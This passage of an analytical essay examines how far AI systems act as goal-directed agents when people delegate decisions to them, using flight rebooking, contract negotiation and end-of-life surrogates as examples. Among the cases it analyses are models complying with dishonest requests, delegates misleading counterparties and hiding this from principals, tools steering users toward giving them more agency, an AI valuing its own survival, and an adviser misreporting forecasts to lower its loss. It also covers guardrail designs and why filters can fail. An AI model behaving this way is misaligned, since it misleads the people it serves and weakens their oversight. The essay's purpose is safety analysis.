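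When Everitt and colleagues tested models in March and April 2025, most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. These results are now old, and they exclude reasoning models, which kept inventing the responses of the simulated environment. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close to full goal-directedness that the remaining gap was uncertain. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. However, the score covers only the goal in the prompt, and someone delegating a decision to a model would also want to know whether it pursues any other goals.

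*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

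They also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered from it a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. Before the model reasoned in writing, the activity contained more information about the general layout and later moves. Afterwards, it contained more about the next move. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these internal maps, so some of its mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

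None of this establishes that the model has a goal of collecting keys. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, and the model may have taken this as a hint that it would need a key. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such ambiguities can't be removed. If a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run is consistent with all three. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching as well as it can. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well somebody's formal model fits the system, and that it isn't objective.

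This argument counts against using a single number to measure how goal-directed a machine is, but it counts less against narrower comparisons. Someone deciding whether to delegate to a model can measure how often it takes steps its task doesn't require, and how much harm those steps do, without settling what the model's goal was.

### Where fixed rules run out

If a person could write down beforehand what to do in every case, a system would need hardly any agency to carry out the instructions. But the number of cases doubles with each independent contingency that may or may not arise. A job with ten such contingencies has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to settle in advance, and a job with twenty has more than a million.

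Some jobs are easier than these figures suggest. If each contingency makes an option better or worse by a fixed amount, ten numbers and a threshold are enough for all 1,024 cases. Fixed amounts don't work when the contingencies interact. If a passenger's flight is cancelled, a replacement that lands at a different airport may be fine unless she left her car at the original one. Even then it may be fine if she arrives before the last train, but not if she has three suitcases. No fixed penalty for "different airport" works in all these cases. A list of rules also covers only what somebody thought of. Chai and Railton point out that built-in responses work well in circumstances that recur but are less flexible when circumstances change.

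How much this matters depends on the job. Renewing a newspaper subscription is close to a standing order. A customer might tell a program to renew if the price has risen by no more than 10%, and otherwise to ask her. Her rule states her intentions, so the program doesn't have to infer them, and it doesn't have to plan because it makes only one payment. It may renew a paper she stopped reading months ago, but that costs her only a year's subscription. Cases outside the rule are rare enough that the program can refer all of them to her.

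To rebook a cancelled flight well, an assistant needs to know why the passenger is travelling, as well as when each option is likely to arrive. Suppose a passenger has told her assistant only to get her to Lisbon, and it finds two options. One leaves this evening with a short connection, and has a 70% chance of getting her there tonight and a 30% chance of leaving her stranded until tomorrow afternoon. The other is a direct flight that lands at ten tomorrow morning. If she is going to a dinner tonight, she should take the connection, because the direct flight would arrive too late. If she has a meeting at noon tomorrow, she should take the direct flight, because the connection has a 30% chance of making her miss the meeting.

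The assistant could find this out from her calendar or by asking her. It then has to compare perhaps twenty itineraries over a day or two, and search again if the airline cancels the next flight too. It selects an action because of the outcome it expects, so it is an agent in the narrow sense. But if it can only book and cancel seats within a spending limit, and its task ends when she lands, it is more like the lending program than a sophisticated agent. C2 is true for this job, but in a form that should worry few people.

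A small manufacturer might want an AI system to negotiate a three-year supply contract over several months. If each side sends twelve letters and has five sensible replies to choose from each time, the exchange can go in 5²⁴ ways, or about 60 quadrillion. The supplier's replies also depend on what it thinks the manufacturer will do. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese, each able to watch the other. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A negotiator likewise has to work out whether each letter from the other side is a bluff.

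The manufacturer's wishes will also change. It may care mostly about price in January, but more about delivery dates by April, after losing an order because parts arrived late. The negotiator has to notice this, or ask, and then revise a plan that already includes concessions it can't take back. It may also have to give up something now for an advantage months later, which a system that plans only one step ahead would never do. If a single system handles all of this without help, it ranks high on every capacity in Chai and Railton's list, and C2 looks right.

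### Delegates without goals of their own

Tallinn warned Karnofsky in 2011 that a pure tool would be unstable. About ten years later, Tallinn and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed supervised delegation, an approach between tools and fully autonomous systems. It relies on AI delegates that would work out what the person wants and adapt as circumstances change, but would have no agency when they had no task.

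Tallinn and Ngo thought that generally intelligent systems would not fit the tool model. A tool's interface determines in advance what a user can do with it, while people can describe almost any task to one another in ordinary language. Someone who put an AI in charge of a company also could not specify each step it should take.

A delegate's task is limited to what the request covers, interpreted with the common sense people use when they follow instructions. A delegate asked to rebook a flight would not cancel the passenger's unused gym membership to pay for it, even if that would be good for her. Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate would leave useful things undone and would not stop its user from making a series of bad choices. They see this as an advantage because it draws a clear line well short of full autonomy. They also want delegates to defer to people. A delegate may refuse to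 do something illegal or unethical, but it should not do what its principal has explicitly forbidden just because it understands her interests better than she does.

Supervised delegation still requires an agent. Tallinn and Ngo concede that a delegate needs a model of what people want and intend, reasonable coherence over time, and motivation sophisticated enough that we can accurately describe the delegate as trying to do something. They therefore accept C2 for broad tasks, and deny only that the agent must also have goals that extend beyond the task.

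It is uncertain whether training can produce such a system, and Tallinn and Ngo give an example of how it might fail. An AI that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps will learn to avoid the traps, because a trapped AI can't finish its task. Its trainers can't tell from this whether it avoids traps to finish its task or because it values survival for its own sake. Tallinn and Ngo suggest sometimes instructing the AI to walk into a trap and rewarding it when it does, so that the two motives lead to different behaviour. The useless key in the maze may be a mild case of the same problem, since a key in a maze usually has a use.

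Trainers can't foresee every such confusion, so Tallinn and Ngo want users to keep evaluating delegates after release. Users would mark down any action outside the task, even a helpful one. Checking whether an action is part of the task is much easier than judging its long-term effects. Tallinn and Ngo doubt this will be enough once the systems become very capable.

Even when a delegate's goals are confined to its task, a large task can give it reasons to act dangerously. A delegate whose only goal is to get the best possible supply contract by June has a reason to mislead the supplier, and perhaps to hide this from its principal. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles rely on goal-directedness being partial. For instance, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A safe task description therefore has to limit the means as well as the end, and longer tasks have more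 possible means to consider.

### Dividing a negotiation among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could do a wide range of work without a single agent capable of all of it. People could divide the work among many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, these services might be able to do anything a general agent could, much as a large company can build an aircraft that no employee could build alone. If he is right, it is a mistake to assume, as C2 does, that a broad job requires an equally broad system.

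The supply negotiation divides fairly well into tasks for separate services. One service compares the supplier's latest letter with the draft contract, and another forecasts how the supplier would respond to various offers. A third writes the offers, and a fourth checks that none exceeds the price limit or contains a false statement. Each service finishes within minutes. Since days pass between letters, the manufacturer's purchasing manager has time to choose the offer herself.

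The strategy that connects one letter to the next is harder to divide. Suppose the manufacturer conceded on price in March so that it could insist on delivery dates in May. Someone has to remember this and decide in May whether the bargain still makes sense. If the manager does this, the services have reduced months of work to perhaps an hour a week without a sophisticated agent, but she has not fully delegated the negotiation. If she also hands over the strategy, some component must keep the plan, revise it and decide which service to call next, and the system as a whole will then do what a negotiating agent does.

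This system could have the goal of winning the negotiation even if no single part of it does. Kenton and colleagues give a reason to look at the whole, using a common kind of reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, aims only to estimate accurately how much reward each action would bring. Another, the actor, aims only to take the action with the highest estimate. If a diagram treats the actor as a mere mechanism, the usual analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect, because the two components together steer the world towards reward.

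Drexler's approach still has advantages when a program keeps the strategy. The program can store the plan in a file that the manager can read, and the service that checks for false statements gains nothing from a better contract. The manager can also replace one service without retraining the rest. These are reasons to expect a divided negotiator to be easier to supervise than a single model that does everything, even if the two have about the same agency overall. Whether a company facing competition could keep paying for the manager's hour a week is an economic question.

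### What people ask for when they can be vague

Anyone who delegates a broad task leaves a lot unsaid, and some people take advantage of this. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked volunteers to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Each report paid one US cent per point on the die, from one to six cents. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

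In their first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported their own rolls, and the other three instructed a machine to report for them. People in the rules group told the machine which number to report for each possible roll. Those in the examples group trained it by choosing one of three data sets: one where every report was honest, one where some were inflated, and one where every report was a six. Those in the goals group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

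| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people gave nearly the same percentages, although those in the machine groups could now choose to report for themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever method they had.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. To cheat through rules, a person has to write that a two should be reported as a six, while on the dial she only has to indicate an interest in profit. But the rules group also cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the reporting therefore seems to have increased cheating even when the instructions were explicit.

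The figure for the dial may include people who did not mean to ask for false reports, because Köbis and colleagues counted every position except "maximize accuracy" as a request to cheat, even if it was only one notch away. But between a third and a half of the participants cheated to the fullest extent when they only had to set a goal, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The pattern also held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

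People usually instruct AI assistants in words, however, and they asked for less cheating in words than with the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. That is close to the result for explicit rules, even though the writers could have been as vague as they liked. There was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human helper. Being free to give vague instructions doesn't seem to be enough to make people more dishonest. A dial with "profit" at one end lets them choose a dishonest option without putting it into words, and a company that designs a delegate can decide whether to provide that option.

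The machine helpers obeyed dishonest requests more often than the human helpers did. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests, while human helpers carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Köbis and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three models date from 2024, so current systems may refuse more or less often.

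The human helpers who refused did so because they cared about something besides the task. A delegate with no goals outside its task has no reason to refuse unless someone adds a prohibition, such as the refusal of illegal or unethical requests that Tallinn and Ngo allow for. The most effective prohibition that Köbis and colleagues tried was a strongly worded ban on cheating in that particular task, placed in the user's message, but outside an experiment the user may be the one who wants to cheat.

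## Building a decision-maker out of a predictor

A predictor can estimate when each replacement for a cancelled flight will arrive, but it can't choose one or pay for it. Somebody has to add code that does those jobs. Suppose a passenger has three options:

| Option | Extra cost | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 hours late |
| B | 240 | 1 hour late |
| C | 60 | The next day |

The programs described below could all use the same predictor, but they treat this passenger quite differently because each gets its goal from a different source.

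### A loop that executes whatever scores best

In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn argued over a few lines of code that Karnofsky had written. In simplified form, they did this:

```
score = work_out_what_the_user_wants(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

Karnofsky thought only `predict` would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He thought a human-level grasp of language was enough to work out what the user wants, and he kept the data and the list of actions fixed. The `report` step would break the winning action into parts and show what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions.

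Tallinn's "master" program in effect replaces the last line with `execute(best)` and runs the loop repeatedly. In his example, the program keeps querying the oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. That goal comes from the master program's author, who might need only a single line to specify it, and not from the oracle. Tallinn added that a bug could make the connection by accident.

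If the passenger's program scores each outcome by cost alone, it books C. She saves 20 compared with A and spends the night at the airport. The predictor may have forecast all three arrival times perfectly, so the mistake is entirely in the score. Suppose C arrives 20 hours late, and someone corrects the score by adding a charge of v for each hour of delay. The totals are then

A: 80 + 5v

B: 240 + v

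C: 60 + 20v

and the program books the flight with the lowest total. C wins only while v is below about 1.3, A wins from there up to 40, and B wins above 40. A person has to choose v, and no improvement in the forecasts will choose it for her.

This loop is an agent in the narrow sense, because the cost-only version would switch to A if the price of C rose to 90. But it only chooses among three flights and makes one booking, so it has about as much agency as the lending program. Tallinn's oxygen program runs the same code with a far longer list of actions, and most of the danger comes from that list.

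The list of actions is also too long for any computer to try in full. An ordinary internet packet can hold about 1,500 bytes, which allows more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ different contents. A working version of the oxygen program would need a component that proposes a few promising actions, and a component that is good at this already does much of what an agent does. Tallinn's master program therefore seems trivial to write for a short list of actions but not for an open-ended one.

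A sufficiently good predictor removes this obstacle. It can predict what capable people would do, so the user doesn't have to list any actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could turn the non-agentic system it proposes into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in could make the system aware of its own situation. Tallinn was therefore right about very good predictors, although the master program needs a cleverer question than the one in his example.

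Karnofsky pointed out that a program that can only send data over the internet won't necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. This limit offers less protection when people can hire workers, move money and rent computers entirely online.

### When the best plan is to give the tool more agency

In Tallinn's scenario, someone has to attach the master program. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could lead people to do this. Suppose you ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources you have. The best plans use those resources efficiently, and they include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets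 smarter.

The plan could be worded differently. It might be complicated and turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

The passenger might see a mild version of this. She asks for the cheapest way to arrive today, and the top answer is to give the program her card details and let it monitor fares until the evening. This is probably good advice, and if she follows it, she will have attached a master program herself.

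A commenter under the essay objected that a tool does nothing by default and, when used, does what it was asked to do, as Google Maps does when it gives someone the route they requested. A tool told to do something finite and then stop would violate that instruction if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. A program can stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that keeps its software running for years.

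Armstrong seems right about that, but he also wrote that the tool would be "motivated" to make us turn it into an agent. A plan's high score doesn't show that the tool has a motive to pursue it. Karnofsky's loop ranks plans by score, and if the user rejects the top one, it reports the next. A program that wanted the top plan might play down its risks or make the other plans look worse. Armstrong said that whether the tool would mislead people depended on the preferences its programmers had given it, so deception requires more than a search for good plans.

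People who ask an open-ended planner for help should expect it to recommend more automation, often for good reasons. They can leave actions that give the program new powers out of `possible_actions`, but they may not notice a plan that gives it new powers indirectly. If the passenger asks a bare predictor what would happen if she handed over her card details, it returns probabilities and doesn't rank plans.

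### Doing what the principal would approve

In Karnofsky's loop, someone or something has to construct the score, and leaving out one consideration was enough to put the passenger on flight C. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a way round this in a 2014 essay on what he called approval-directed agents. His program estimates how highly a person would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

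```
for each action in possible_actions:
    rating = predict(her rating of this action after long thought)
    if rating is the highest so far:
        best = action
execute(best)
```

This looks almost the same as the loop above, but it scores the action instead of the outcome. Minimising cost rewards a program for finding a way to cheat the airline, if one exists. An approval-directed program would give that idea a low rating even if nobody had anticipated and forbidden it, provided the program correctly predicts that the passenger would disapprove.

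Christiano also argued that mistakes would be easier to correct. A program with a mistaken long-term goal has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. An approval-directed program has no such reason if it predicts that the person would approve of being able to change it. This advantage depends on predicting her approval correctly in the situations where it matters most.

A simpler program predicts which option she would choose. Suppose that, from her past bookings, the predictor assigns probabilities of 0.25 to A, 0.70 to B and 0.05 to C. The program books B, which costs 160 more than A, without being given any figure for how much she values an hour. If the predictor is well calibrated, she would have chosen another flight in 30% of cases like this one, so a cautious designer might have the program ask her whenever the highest probability is below 0.80.

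People sometimes choose things they would not approve of on reflection. Someone booking a flight on her phone at midnight may click on the cheapest one and regret it the next morning, and a program trained on her clicks will repeat the mistake. Christiano's condition that she consider the action at length is meant to avoid this. But people rarely think at length about a booking, so a predictor has few such judgements to learn from and has to extrapolate.

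In both versions the goal comes from the principal, through her past choices or her answers to questions. Whether the whole program is an agent is harder to settle. It never compares outcomes itself. But if flight B started landing at an airport two hours from her hotel, she would stop choosing it, and if the predictor correctly predicted that, the program would stop booking it. By Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the program therefore adapts to consequences to the extent that the predictor correctly predicts how she would, and its goal-directedness comes from hers.

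Rebooking this way involves very little agency. If the program instead predicts each move of an expert negotiator over several months, it will bluff and make concessions when she would. It would then negotiate like an agent, even though its code doesn't include winning as a goal. C2 still holds here, but the goals are copied from a particular person, and people can learn about them by asking her.

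### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors often need a decision from a patient who can't make one, so they usually turn to a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) explains that, under traditional medical ethics, surrogates should use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate tries to do what is best for the patient's welfare. Substituted judgment is the same task the choice-predicting program performs with the flights.

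Surrogates are not especially good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients stated their treatment preferences for hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better either when the patient had chosen them or when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

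William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that a crude statistical rule, predicting whatever most elderly patients preferred, was about as accurate as asking the surrogates those patients had chosen. In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed building on this with a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various circumstances, and a program would use the results to predict what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. Rid and Wendler wanted it to help people decide, which would make it a tool. It would become part of a delegate only if a hospital let its output determine the treatment.

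These accuracy figures can mislead. Suppose 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment. A program that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the review, but it is wrong about every patient who wants the treatment. If the treatment keeps people alive, those patients die against their wishes. A surrogate who is right 68% of the time may make mistakes in both directions, but has some chance of noticing that a patient is unusual.

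The program may also repeatedly get the same minority of patients wrong, even if its rule fits the majority well. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to resuscitate them, which reflects historical mistrust and cultural differences. Medical records also tend to leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

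One remedy is to predict from the patient's own records rather than those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor that uses a language model to learn from what the patient has written or said. Such a predictor could also use the patient's earlier treatment choices, data from wearable devices and recorded conversations. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* predicts that individual models will do much better than models of whole populations. That seems plausible for patients who have left a lot of evidence, but a few thousand emails about work and holidays may not show whether the patient would want a ventilator.

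Testing these systems is difficult because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction. Researchers have to rely on hypothetical choices, and people may choose differently once they are ill. Testing whether a system responds to a patient's values at all is easier. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes such a test of advice from four language models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took a clinical case and added a statement from the patient, such as a preference for quality of life over a longer life. They used six kinds of value, each in two opposite versions, and a control with no stated preference.

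Each model had to recommend a treatment, rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and indicate whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. It is sensible to collect both the recommendation and the report of influence, because a model might report that it took the patient's wishes into account while recommending the same treatment to patients with opposite wishes. Such a system would fail as a substitute for the patient, even if its overall accuracy looked respectable.

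Some objections would remain even if the predictions were excellent. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that a population-based predictor relies on naked statistical evidence. The fact that most people of a patient's age and sex would refuse a treatment has no direct connection to the patient's own reasons, just as a high crime rate in a suspect's neighbourhood is no basis for convicting the suspect. A personalised predictor partly answers this objection, because its evidence comes from the patient.

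Another objection is that patients care about who makes the decision as well as what is decided. A mother may prefer that her daughter choose her treatment, even knowing that the daughter will sometimes get it wrong. If so, a program that perfectly predicted what the mother would choose and acted on it would still go against her wishes. So would a sophisticated agent, so this objection counts against delegating the decision to any machine and does not support C2.

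### A predictor that can only block

The predictor has a smaller job in LawZero's design. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold consult some other system for proposals and use the predictor as a guardrail, which estimates whether a proposal would cause a harm that people have specified:

```
proposal = propose(request)
risk_if_done = predict(harm, if we do proposal)
risk_if_not = predict(harm, if we do nothing)
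if log_odds(risk_if_done) - log_odds(risk_if_not) >= limit:
    fall_back()
else:
    execute(proposal)
```

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the choice-predicting program proposes flight B, but only an unfamiliar website still has seats. The harm that people have specified is that someone steals the passenger's card or passport details within a month. The predictor puts the risk at 0.03 if the program books and 0.01 if it does nothing. The difference is

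ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12.

With a limit of 1, the guardrail blocks the booking. The program might then book A, her second most likely choice, if the airline sells that seat itself.

A limit in log-odds caps the factor by which an action can multiply the odds. If doing nothing carries a 1% risk, a limit of 1 blocks any action that would raise the risk to about 2.7% or more, but if doing nothing carries a 30% risk, the same limit allows an action that raises it to 53%. Someone who cares about the number of extra victims would want a stricter limit in the second case.

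Blocking the booking also leaves the passenger at the airport. If the specified harm were being stranded overnight, the predictor might estimate the risk at 0.05 with the booking and 0.95 without it. The change in risk would be negative, so the rule would count it as zero and the program would book B. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe default, and they acknowledge that cases where withholding itself carries risk need a different analysis. A system that acts also needs a cautious default action for when its proposal seems too risky.

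The same booking can therefore pass or fail depending on which harm somebody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harm a very difficult normative question and don't try to settle it. They argue that the definition need not be perfect, because it only affects what the guardrail blocks. That is reassuring about the predictor, which never tries to prevent the harm, but the guardrail might still let through a booking that causes an unlisted harm the passenger cares about.

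In this design, the goal comes from the user's request and the system that makes the proposals, while people decide what counts as harm and set the limit on it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the proposals may come from an untrusted agent, in which case the whole system may be agentic even though the predictor is not. They argue that a scaffold can search databases and run simulations while the predictor stays honest and does not act. This is their answer to the objection that competitive AI must be active because it has to gather information, use tools and adapt.

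The reply works best when the scaffold is ordinary code that anyone can inspect, as in the flight program. If a large trained agent makes the proposals, some of the agency, including some of the agent's goals, is in billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The guardrail may still stop the agent from doing harm.

### What the guarantee covers

Karnofsky asked which of his functions worried Tallinn, who named `predict`. Tallinn had already argued that hidden goals are hard to rule out, because an oracle might be maximising the chance that its answer is true. The 2026 theorem addresses this worry fairly directly. It concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that keeps underestimating a harm, letting a dangerous series of outputs past the guardrail.

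Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than some limit for the whole system, compared with never releasing any answer. They group possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. Within any band, let R be the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then, at every stage of training,

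probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody can currently compute the real ones.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

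0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. That matters because errors in real systems often share a cause. A predictor that had never learned how people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. They recognise a version of this problem. Their argument weakens if the training loss hardly penalises the dangerous errors.

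The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does favour.

The proof takes only a few lines once a bound on C is assumed, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove it. If the claim about C fails, a weaker result still holds. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal one, and the system is then safe if the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This result does not protect against dangerous predictors that appear earlier in training.

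The guarantee also leaves out much of what someone delegating a decision would worry about. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of an honest predictor, or the safety of agents built on top of one. The design is also unfinished. Before training, the system has to separate established facts from what people have merely claimed, and Bengio and colleagues state what this step must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

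Small risks can also add up. Suppose a program takes ten actions, each of which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the same harm. Each action stays within a limit of 1. If the increases add, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148, so a harm that started with a probability of 0.1% ends at about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the whole series of outputs is safe, and they suggest that spreading a risk budget over many decisions is one way to support it. This matters much more for a negotiation lasting several months than for a single rebooking.

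### Can one system judge another's proposals?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that no outside filter can be relied on to make a powerful AI system safe. Its proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. They show that, for some models, a filter weaker than the model cannot tell harmful requests from innocent ones, because finding the hidden harm takes more computation than the filter can do. In some cases, even a filter more powerful than the model fails when it screens outputs.

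The paper applies these results to LawZero's design, the Scientist AI. Bengio's 2025 paper accepts that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. One objection is that if people had a trustworthy system that capable, they would have little reason to use the untrusted one. The 2025 paper also suggests using one Scientist AI to propose experiments and a stronger one to check them. It is unclear why the second is needed if the Scientist AI is as trustworthy as its designers hope, and if it isn't, the second may miss dangerous proposals.

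LawZero's 2026 paper does not cite this objection, but the two LawZero papers contain an answer to its point about the second system. An honest predictor can do harm by answering accurately, for example when someone asks how to design a biological weapon. The guardrail is meant to withhold such answers, so having one doesn't imply that the predictor is dishonest.

The impossibility proofs also use models constructed to defeat a filter. They show that no filter works for every possible model, which is a good reason to distrust claims of a perfect one, but they don't show that filters fail for the models people build or for every kind of decision. A program that can only book flight A, B or C leaves little room for hidden harm, and a guardrail can check the price, seller and arrival time. It is much harder to check a long piece of software or a plan for reorganising a company.

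A stronger form of the objection is that judging harm sometimes requires agency, because carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. But an agent couldn't know the harm of such an action beforehand either. It could only act and learn from the damage. People who want to avoid the damage would do better to start with a small, reversible trial, which a scaffold can run if somebody has approved it.

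Booking the flight does not require the untrusted system. An ordinary search program can list the seats, and the predictor can estimate which one the passenger would choose and whether booking it is risky. The untrusted system is more useful in a supply negotiation, which requires something that can invent offers. A trustworthy predictor might help with that too, if the scaffold had it predict what a good negotiator would write. But the scaffold would then be building an agent out of the predictor's answers, and LawZero's guarantee does not cover that agent.

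## Predictions and advice that change what happens

LawZero's guarantee relies on training that never rewards a forecast for its effects. Such training is harder to arrange because people usually ask for forecasts in order to act on them, which gives the forecasts effects.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A thousand commuters can drive into a city by a main road or a back road. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. One morning 300 cars are on the main road, so a route planner forecasts 26 minutes and shows this to all thousand drivers. They all take the main road, and the trip takes 40 minutes. If the planner forecasts 40 minutes the next day, everyone takes the back road, and the main road would take only 20.

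If drivers choose the main road whenever its forecast is below 30 minutes, no single forecast shown to everyone can come true. The closest is 30 minutes, which is wrong by ten. The planner could instead send 500 drivers down each road, so that both take 30 minutes, but that would be allocating traffic, which is closer to making a decision than to forecasting.

Researchers call predictions that alter the data they are meant to predict *performative*, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave a mathematical account of them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less, and the forecast looks wrong in hindsight, largely because people acted on it.

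A forecast can also make itself come true, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

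f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the last term is zero and the forecast is exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty. Other forecasts are inaccurate. For example, printing 0.5 leads to a probability of about 0.48, and printing 0.7 leads to about 0.72. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, the forecast would gradually fall from 0.5 to 0.1 but rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so the bank's survival could depend on the newspaper's first forecast.

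### An adviser with a stake in the decision

Forecasters often earn a score based on squared error. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, her expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only if she reports q, so she does best by reporting honestly as long as her report can't affect the event. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. She normally can't change that, but she can if someone acts on her report.

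Let action A succeed with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.05. The adviser knows both figures. The principal takes whichever action the adviser reports as likelier to succeed, and scores only that forecast, because nobody can observe what the other action would have led to. If the adviser is honest, the principal takes A and the adviser's expected loss is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

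If the adviser reports 0.04 for A and the true 0.05 for B, the principal takes B. The expected loss is then

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

The lie cuts the adviser's loss by four fifths, but it also cuts the principal's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The principal is unlikely to discover the lie, because the false figure is about an action that nobody took. The adviser lies only because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's, and the same lie would reduce its loss if B had any chance of success below 40%.

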